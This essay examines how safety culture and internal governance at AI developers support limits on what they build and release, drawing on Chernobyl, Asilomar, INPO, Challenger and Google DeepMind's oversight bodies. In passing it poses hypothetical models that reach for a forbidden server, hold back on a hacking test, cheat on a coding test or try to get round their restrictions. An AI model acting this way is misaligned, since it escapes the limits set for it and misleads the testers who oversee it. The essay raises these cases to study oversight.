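# How the cultures and internal governance of AI developers support limits on what they build and release

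## Safety culture, layers of control and why one depends on the other

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they mostly decide for themselves what to train, what to release and when to stop. The relevant laws are recent and leave most of these decisions to the companies. Limits on what they build and release therefore depend largely on arrangements that outsiders seldom see, such as who tests a new model for dangerous abilities, who reads the results, whether anyone can delay a launch, and what happens to an employee who asks for a delay. These arrangements include formal internal governance, meaning the review committees, boards, audit teams and written policies through which a company controls its own work, and an informal culture, meaning how staff and managers habitually respond to warnings.

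Some developers have also announced self-imposed limits, which are things they say they will not build, release or permit, although no law forbids them. In December 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the company would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Microsoft would judge when a system had that potential and would bear the cost of stopping. Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* notes that critics doubt such pledges can hold against rivals that have promised less.

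Suleyman had earlier argued for containment, which is much broader than a company's promise. *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, defines it as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies at any stage", both during development and after release. In the extract that Rowe (2025) published as *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman argues that containment is needed because makers soon lose control of what they make. Thomas Edison, for example, intended the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted music.

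Containment on this scale takes engineering, law and politics as well as culture, and the precedents are poor. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a paraphrase of Suleyman's book, lists attempts to hold back the printing press and the crossbow, none of which worked in the long run. The book's chapter titles run from "Containment Is Not Possible" to "Containment Must Be Possible", and a review in Issues in Science and Technology found his proposals for getting from the first to the second the most problematic part of the book. A developer's own contribution comes before release, while one organisation still holds the model and can decide not to go on. Whether it does so depends on somebody inside noticing a danger, saying so and being listened to.

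### What the Chernobyl inquiries meant by safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. A panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their report on the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The term came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant, so the panel wrote a definition. IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In any industry, safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation treat danger when no rule or supervisor is forcing them.

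One detail of the accident shows why the last few words matter. Before the explosion, the operators ran the reactor at half power for about eleven hours with its emergency cooling system switched off. The IAEA panel at first called this a breach of procedure. In its revised account of 1992, the panel accepted that the plant's rules allowed it, since the chief engineer had given permission, and concluded that it had no effect on the explosion. The panel still criticised the plant, because those eleven hours were not part of the planned test and the staff seem to have thought little of running the reactor for so long without a vital safety system.

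The panel wrote in 1991 that good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It divided safety culture into a framework, which management is accountable for, and the response of the individuals who work within it. Management has to supply clear responsibilities, enough staff and money, and rewards that do not favour output over safety. Individuals have to bring "a questioning attitude" to each task, asking what could go wrong and what they would do if it did. The panel also predicted that everyone in the industry would insist they were already doing this.

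That reaction makes culture hard to inspect from outside. A later IAEA guide warned that even thorough checks of equipment and paperwork may not reveal how strong it is. AI developers' paperwork also contains little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve companies' published safety policies, and eight scored 10% or lower for "risk culture".

### Habits of organisations that rarely fail

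Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, of the University of Michigan's business school, instead studied organisations with good safety records. A high-reliability organisation runs dangerous operations with very few serious accidents; aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples. Weick and Sutcliffe found five traits that such organisations share. The descriptions below follow Soule's *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* and *Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022), a summary by MRO, a body that oversees part of the North American power grid. The AI examples are hypothetical.

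| Trait | What people do | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and ask whether they were good or merely lucky | A model tries to reach a forbidden server during a test and fails; the team investigates anyway |
| Reluctance to simplify | Resist the first easy explanation | A model does badly on a test of hacking skill; the testers check whether it was holding back before they call it harmless |
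| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening now, above all when something changes | Managers know which unreleased models staff are running inside the company, and with what permissions |
| Commitment to resilience | Keep paying for training and repairs, so as to recover quickly | Engineers rehearse withdrawing a released model at short notice |
| Deference to expertise | Let authority pass to whoever knows most about the problem | The engineer who ran the safety tests can hold a launch, whatever the vice-president's calendar says |

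Soule classes the first three as ways of keeping problems contained and the other two as ways of quickly containing them again if they escape. None of them is easy to keep up. University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected* explains that success tends to make people overconfident in what they already do and unreceptive to contrary views. A developer that has had a string of smooth launches therefore has particular reason to worry. Weick and Sutcliffe work from case studies and theory, according to AHRQ PSNet (2016), a US health agency's patient-safety site. That evidence supports the list as a description of careful organisations, but it is weaker support for the idea that a company could become one by copying the list.

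All five traits depend on bad news reaching someone who can use it. The sociologist Ron Westrum used this flow of information to sort organisations into three types, which Geraghty summarises in *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*. In a "pathological" organisation, where power matters most, people punish the messenger and respond to failure by finding a scapegoat. A "bureaucratic" organisation runs on rules and departmental boundaries, and tends to neglect messengers. A "generative" organisation cares most about performance, so it trains people to bring bad news and treats failure as a reason to inquire. Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model gives usable advice on making a pathogen. In a pathological company, she loses her place on the project. In a bureaucratic one, her report joins another department's queue and the launch goes ahead. In a generative one, the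 launch team asks her to show them what she found, and her test becomes part of every later release. Case studies and some systematic research connect generative cultures with better error reporting and better safety, though the link is not yet firmly established.

An organisation's safety standards can also slip when nobody is punished for reporting problems. Diane Vaughan, who investigated the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In spring, for example, an AI developer might open a full investigation when a model cheats on a coding test. By autumn, after twenty harmless repeats, its engineers might list the behaviour as a known quirk, though nobody decided to take a larger risk. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare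 AI development with past industrial disasters. They find the conditions for this kind of drift across the information technology sector, including constant time pressure and a dislike of bad news.

### Three lines of defence

Most industries that do dangerous work back up good habits with several layers of checks, so that if one fails, another can still catch the problem. This arrangement is called layered governance, and its layers are staff, a review body, executives, the board, outside auditors and finally the law. For the layers inside a company, the most common design is the "three lines of defence", which became popular in finance after the crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, set out who would belong to each line at an AI developer.

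The first line is the people who create and manage the risk. At a research laboratory these are the research leads, who build a model and must also work out what harm it could do, reduce that harm and report on it. The second line is the people who oversee the risk, typically a risk management team and the lawyers and compliance staff. They supply expertise that the builders lack and are supposed to challenge the builders' work. The last line is the internal auditors, who examine both builders and overseers and report directly to the board of directors. According to Schuett, they report directly because most directors on an audit committee work part-time and would otherwise know only what the executives tell them.

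In the pathogen example, the research lead has to test for that ability before release. The risk team asks whether the test was hard enough, and whether a more patient tester would have got a more dangerous answer from the model. The auditor asks whether the risk team's objections have ever changed a launch, and reports the answer to the board.

The design is close to standard elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. As of 2022 he could find no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies did have internal audit teams. He also found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk anywhere. Critics can point to several weaknesses. Overseers work close to the people pursuing profit and can pick up their appetite for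 risk. They may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. A company with three layers of control can also seem safer than it is, because the people in each layer assume that someone in another is watching.

Schuett still thinks the design is worth having, because some gaps in coverage arise when nobody knows who is responsible for a risk, and assigning duties clearly would expose those gaps. But he concedes that neither structure nor able and willing people are enough on their own.

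### What a shared failure does to three good checks

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer runs three checks on a new model, and each misses 10% of dangers. If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, all three will miss only one danger in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Pressure to meet a launch deadline could disable all three checks together. The builders might cut the tests short, the risk team might approve the results without scrutiny, and the auditors might postpone their review until the next quarter. If this happens 5% of the time, every danger gets through in those cases. Even if the checks work as well as before in the other 95%, the share of dangers missed rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times worse. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single pressure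 or fault disables several layers at once.

The same sum shows which repairs are worth making.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Dangers missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, no shared failure | 0.1% |
| Three checks, all disabled by pressure 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| A fourth check, open to the same pressure | 5.0% |
| Three checks, with pressure disabling them half as often | 2.6% |
| A fourth check that the pressure cannot reach | 0.5% |

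Adding another committee inside the same company prevents almost no misses. Halving the number of occasions on which everyone gives way to a deadline cuts the misses nearly in half, and culture largely determines how often everyone gives way. If the tester expects to be heard and her manager expects not to be punished for the delay, fewer checks fail under deadline pressure. The last row supports the case for outside auditors and for law, but only if the deadline cannot affect them, which is doubtful for an auditor who relies on the developer for access or fees.

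Kroll and colleagues would distrust even the corrected calculation. They argue that multiplying small failure rates gives organisations a false sense of control. In their view, the familiar Swiss cheese picture of safety, in which an accident happens only when the holes in the slices line up, wrongly treats the holes as random. They add that accidents can happen when no part has failed, because the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the 0.1% literally, but if anything it strengthens the main lesson of the calculation, since unforeseen interactions are another way for several checks to fail together.

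The Soviet Union had several layers of control over its nuclear plants, but they did not prevent the Chernobyl accident. In 1983, three years before the explosion, engineers at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor, discovered that inserting the control rods for an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised design changes, but he made none, and the plants never adopted the precautions he recommended for their operating instructions. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but at Chernobyl they did, in almost every detail. The designers, the operators and the regulator had each had a chance to act on the warning. The IAEA panel traced the accident to deficient safety culture in all three, and found the regulator too weak to resist "pressures for production".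 Soviet regulations contained many of the right requirements, but the authorities did not enforce them.

### Whether AI developers can have such a culture

Evidence that culture matters does not show that a company can create a safety culture, and a common objection is that culture cannot be installed like a component. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety emerges from the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines, and they sharply criticize audits and documentation that companies carry out without asking whether anyone is safer as a result. On this view, a developer does not acquire a safety culture just by appointing a chief risk officer and writing a policy.

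The IAEA panel argued in 1991 that managers cannot order people to have the right attitudes, but they control most of what forms those attitudes. They decide whether bonuses reward output alone, and whether punishment for mistakes is so harsh that staff hide them. When a restart is delayed for safety reasons, staff notice whether managers defend the delay or complain about it. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes influence in both directions, with culture driving how well an organisation manages safety and the routines of managing safety helping the culture to mature. The Academies qualify this with "in theory", which seems right. So a developer can begin with structure, provided its managers sometimes accept setbacks because of it. Staff probably learn more from seeing a launch delayed because a tester objected than from the policy that allowed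 her to object.

The other objection is harder to answer. David Manheim, who has written on safety culture for AI, points out that safety cultures in other fields rest on broad agreement about the dangers, which AI lacks. Pilots and reactor crews can also die from their own mistakes, and they rehearse for known hazards with checklists and drills. The worst harms from AI are rare or have yet to happen, and would fall mostly on people outside the company. Many staff at AI companies come from universities, where researchers seldom have to consider the dangers of their work, or from start-ups that prize speed.

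CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* reports on a January 2023 workshop where safety engineers, AI researchers and lawyers discussed what stops people from defining a "safe" AI system. They mainly blamed the difficulty of predicting malfunctions and longer-term effects. Commercial aviation can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) explains that no such figure makes sense for AI alignment, the work of keeping a system's behaviour compatible with human values, because alignment lacks base rates and well-defined failure modes, and the systems keep changing.

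Navaie avoids this problem by dropping the numerical target and requiring stronger proof when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo. That is sensible, but it needs people who check one another's claims, and in a small pilot Navaie found no independent verification in any of ten alignment papers. With only ten papers and one coder, the pilot suggests a gap but can't establish its size. Manheim looks for substitutes for the checklist in red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a company's own systems), audits, and formal exercises in imagining what could go wrong.

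*Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025) records a remark by the engineer Missy Cummings that safety is always a social construct, a level of risk that people have agreed to accept. If so, aviation had to reach such an agreement too, and AI developers can still reach one, though they are behind. They can start without a theory of catastrophe, because almost anyone would say that a model has failed if it enters a computer system without permission, and that a company has failed if it skips a test it promised to run.

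## Precedents from biology, nuclear power and spaceflight

In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to put off certain experiments because of a danger that nobody had yet observed. Like AI developers today, they had no accident statistics and no settled theory of what could go wrong. American nuclear operators organised to police one another only after a serious accident. NASA had both rules and warnings but still launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

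### The halt of 1974

The biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different species. A researcher cuts open a small loop of bacterial DNA with an enzyme, inserts a piece of DNA from, say, a frog, and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease.

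Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to hold back. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz told a workshop about his laboratory's plans for a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a researcher at the workshop, telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes into a gut bacterium. Pollack had no authority over Berg, but Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed this part of the work that autumn. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives this account. Fredrickson ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote its rules for the field.

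By 1973 other groups had made the technique much easier, and scientists at a summer conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique and had as much to lose from the delay as anyone.

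Nobody could enforce the request and many scientists protested, yet the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The letter asked for little, which probably helped. It called for a halt to only particular experiments and for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow.

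That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, and it was quarrelsome. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

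### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced a ban with a proposal that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment, and that researchers should revise both as they learned more. It combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses organisms too weak to survive outside it.

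NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. In 1976 it issued stricter guidelines of its own (NIH, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*). These banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK, after the K-12 strain of *E. coli*).

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
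| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure that keeps air flowing into the laboratory, never out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A K-12 strain altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
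| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

A higher level on one scale could partly make up for a lower level on the other. Under the Asilomar statement, a researcher who wanted to copy a purified, harmless stretch of virus DNA in ordinary laboratory bacteria needed a moderate-risk laboratory. Once safer bacteria became available, a low-risk laboratory might be enough. This gave biologists who disliked the restrictions a reason to develop safer bacteria, and some of them stayed up late at Asilomar designing a strain. Anthropic later modelled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels, but AI developers have no settled equivalent of a bacterium that dies when it escapes.

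Institutional biosafety committees, one at each university that did the research, handled much of the daily supervision. They oversaw how their colleagues applied the guidelines and had to review certain experiments in advance. Some experiments also needed NIH's approval. From December 1978, each committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official.

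In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month stop to the riskier (P3 and P4) recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research, largely under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The board is a useful counterexample when AI developers imply that only specialists can judge their work, though it had published rules to start from.

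The guidelines were not law. They first bound only the research that NIH paid for, and other federal agencies then adopted them. An agency could enforce them on anyone who received federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but private companies were free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several meant to close gaps like this, but none reached the floor of either chamber. NIH eventually set up a voluntary scheme for companies to register their experiments.

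### What Asilomar left out

Some scientists objected at the time that the profession was judging itself. In an open letter that participants received on the third morning, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and asked for the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises a related criticism that Shobita Parthasarathy made fifty years later, that by celebrating Asilomar as a model of self-regulation, scientists may have made it harder for themselves to take public concerns seriously.

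The organisers also excluded biological weapons from the agenda, on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, while proposing secret weapons work with the same techniques. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, thinks the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting existed to support a decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. Biosafety Now is a campaign group and Wright is a member, but the omission matters because safety cabinets and weakened bacteria protect people from accidents in a careful laboratory and can't stop a government that wants dangerous bacteria.

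The limits the scientists did agree on lasted until there was better evidence. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause disease. NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978, exempted some experiments, and kept revising the rules about every three months. By 1983, Talbot could report millions of engineered clones and no demonstrated hazard.

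Fredrickson argues that later good luck doesn't show the halt was unnecessary, since nobody in 1975 could have known how things would turn out, and that seems right. Arguably the most impressive part is how NIH loosened its requirements. It did so after tests and public hearings, while opening its advisory committee, originally 14 scientists, to lawyers, ethicists and others.

Several conditions made restraint easier for the biologists than it would be for AI developers. The leading researchers formed a small circle who met at the same conferences and relied on one another's good opinion. Most of the American ones depended on a single funder. As Berg and colleagues noted, the technique had no practical application yet, so researchers who paused for seven months lost some experiments and credit for being first, but no sales. AI also has few leading developers, but each has its own investors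 and customers, and none depends on a public agency that can withdraw its money. A developer that held back would lose income to its closest rivals. The biologists were guessing at what could go wrong, as AI developers often are, but they could easily test their guesses by checking whether a given strain survived outside the laboratory.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power companies, by contrast, had plenty of income at stake and adopted limits after an accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American plant operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants.

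INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant, accredits training, circulates lessons from mishaps and helps struggling plants, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes. The teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead with paperwork. INPO keeps its evaluations private, so a plant manager can admit a weakness without making it public.

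The pressure comes when chief executives meet to discuss the plant evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the chief executives of all the companies meet several times a year and must attend the session on evaluations. An executive whose plant has done badly therefore sits in a room with the people whose opinion he probably values most. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, told the journal that he was always clear about what was going on at his company's nuclear station but "less so" about two of its coal-fired units. Unlike a typical part-time director, he had outsiders checking the nuclear plant and other chief executives who would ask him about it.

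Evaluations can also affect what an operator pays for insurance, although Claims Journal gives more credit to the chief executives' involvement than to any penalty. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, creates a larger financial tie between the companies. After an accident at any one reactor, the owners of all the reactors can have to pay retrospective premiums. According to Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity*, this self-insurance requirement grew from $560 million to $9.3 billion in the decades after Three Mile Island. A careless operator can therefore cost careful ones money, as well as turn the public against every plant in the country.

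*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, takes its title from this predicament. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and argues that it was remarkably effective, even though people usually expect an industry to go easy on itself. Safety did improve greatly, but it is hard to tell how much of that INPO achieved. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own supervision over the same period and could order a plant to close, so an operator that ignored its peers still had to answer to the regulator. INPO's evaluations are also private, which leaves outsiders with little to check.

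The arrangement has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant belonged to INPO and was subject to the regulator throughout the years of corrosion, but neither body's inspections stopped it. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing reprinted a report by government auditors that criticized the regulator's handling of the case, along with INPO's principles for a strong safety culture.

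AI developers could copy the inspections fairly easily, because there are few companies and an engineer from one would quickly see whether another's safety tests were serious. The incentives to submit to inspection would be harder to reproduce. American utilities mostly serve separate territories and lose nothing by teaching a neighbour to run its reactor well, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. No law makes one AI company pay for another's accident. A disaster at one might bring restrictions on all, which gives them some shared interest, but that threat is less definite than a legal duty to pay. AI developers also have no regulator with comparable power to shut down their operations if peer pressure fails. Nuclear operators also knew what they were trying to prevent, so inspectors could look for the valve faults and operator errors that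 had led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

NASA engineers had known for years about the weakness that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed each joint between them. Hot gas was never supposed to reach either ring. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Two further memos went to the chief engineer for the boosters, and investigators never found a reply.

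In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (about 1.3 millimetres) into a main O-ring in a booster joint. The 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody reported this in the top-level review before the next flight. By the end of 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had accepted that the backup ring might not work and that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle, but the flights continued. As the damage recurred, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

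Diane Vaughan's account of this normalisation of deviance depends on seeing each flight as the engineers did. In a chapter in NASA (2006), she points out that the shuttle was experimental and came back from every mission with something unexpected, so a damaged seal was one anomaly among many. The engineers examined the first case and calculated that the seal could survive worse, which set a precedent for the second. The warnings were also mixed. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some warnings looked like freak events. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed normal for the joint.

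NASA grounded the shuttle for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the danger was plain, but it would not delay launches for a problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand. Vaughan attributes this to years of tight budgets and ambitious promises, which had turned an engineering culture into what she calls a "culture of production". The people involved had followed the rules and believed that doing so made the flights safe.

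The commission put more weight on broken communication. In July 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know the constraint existed. The commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

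That may be true of one morning in 1986, but Vaughan has strong evidence that better reporting was not enough. NASA reformed its procedures after Challenger, yet it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after treating another recurring fault, foam breaking off and striking the vehicle, as routine maintenance. This time there were no memos raising concerns for managers to miss, because the engineers had stopped worrying too.

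### The evening the burden of proof changed sides

The Challenger launch could still have been stopped on 27 January 1986, the day before lift-off. Forecasters predicted a launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. In a conference call that evening, they recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature for which they had flight experience.

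According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's managers asked Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, to quantify his concern, and he could not. He had seen far more soot behind the seals after the coldest flight than after others, but somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked as well. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes alone with their staff and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection, and the next morning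 a booster joint failed and all seven crew members died.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail. He said that "the roles kind of switched" and that he had not noticed until days afterwards.

The switch mattered because the evidence was too thin to prove either side right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cold makes a seal fail on one launch in five. Three cold launches in a row would still all succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). With that record, neither an engineer who expects the next launch to fail nor a manager who expects it to be safe can prove their case. The decision therefore depends on which of them the rules require to supply proof, because that person will lose the argument.

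AI developers face the same choice with weaker evidence. A tester might find that a new model occasionally tries to get round its restrictions, but be unable to say how often it would do so among millions of users or how much harm would follow. If she has to prove that the release would be disastrous in order to delay it, she will nearly always fail. NASA's engineers at least had a part they could measure and a failure they could describe. NASA also both flew the shuttle and decided whether it was fit to fly, much as AI developers decide for themselves whether most of their models are fit to release. Its procedures already required contractors to certify in writing that their equipment was ready, but the certificate Thiokol signed on 9 January did not mention the O-rings.

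## Google and DeepMind: ethics boards, an outside council and a weapons pledge

DeepMind's founders asked for a separate check on their work long before they had a dangerous system to release, because they did not want to judge it alone, as NASA had judged the shuttle. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Over the next twelve years the two companies tried an ethics board, a panel of health reviewers, an advisory council and a list of forbidden uses, and DeepMind asked to become a separate legal entity.

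### A board with great powers and no known members

Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google was setting up an ethics board, on the day its purchase of DeepMind became public. Suleyman told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling.

The board had strong powers on paper. According to 9to5Google, which drew on reporting by the magazine 1843, the companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and it gave the board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind produced, "whenever it may be created". Few companies have bought a laboratory without getting the rights to its most valuable possible product. But AGI did not exist, so the board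 could go for years without using its power over it.

Three years after Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the ethics board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met, The Guardian reported after asking both companies several times. 9to5Google mentions a rumour that all three founders were members. If they were, the board protected DeepMind from Google but was little check on DeepMind itself. Nuclear operators' evaluations of one another are also private, but the other chief executives see them.

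DeepMind was more open about its health work. In 2016 it invited a panel of unpaid outsiders, led by the former British MP Julian Huppert, to examine DeepMind Health, a unit that built software for hospitals. The reviewers could question staff, commission their own experts and publish an annual report, but they could not block a project. *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, a first-person account from the University of Cambridge, explains that DeepMind expected its move into healthcare to attract criticism. Its author hoped that such oversight would push companies to do more than the law requires.

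In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that DeepMind's first hospital partner, the Royal Free hospital trust in London, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The panel reviewing DeepMind Health published a second report in 2018, but that November Google announced that it would absorb the health unit into a new division of its own, and the panel came to an end. Its members had been free to criticise DeepMind but had no say in whether DeepMind Health continued.

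### Project Maven and the list of forbidden uses

Staff protests led to Google's best-known limit on its AI work. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees learned of it, several thousand signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in which they said the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and within days Pichai published the company's AI Principles.

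Most of the principles were broad aims, such as being socially beneficial, but one section was headed "Applications we will not pursue". *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes its two most important entries: AI for weapons whose main purpose is to hurt people or directly help someone hurt them, and surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

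Later in 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. That year DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, the senior engineer who led Google's AI research, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

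No law required Google to keep either promise. The employees had won the list by threatening the company with embarrassment and the loss of skilled people, but the list gave them no formal say in how executives interpreted or changed it.

### A council that never met

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard cases under the principles. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a report. Suleyman, who had spent two years on the project, told 80,000 Hours that its members had no legal power to block a technology or investigate beyond their brief, and would have depended on what the company chose to show them. He still thought the council was a significant first step towards outside scrutiny.

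One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April, before the council had met, Google dissolved it and said it would look for other ways to get outside opinions.

Suleyman blames a "cancel culture" in which campaigners pressed members to resign. He recalls that three of the nine members resigned, followed by James, and that these departures made the council untenable. But Google's announcement listed eight members, and only one, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had publicly withdrawn by the time the company ended the council. Google appears, from the public record, to have closed it while most members were still prepared to serve.

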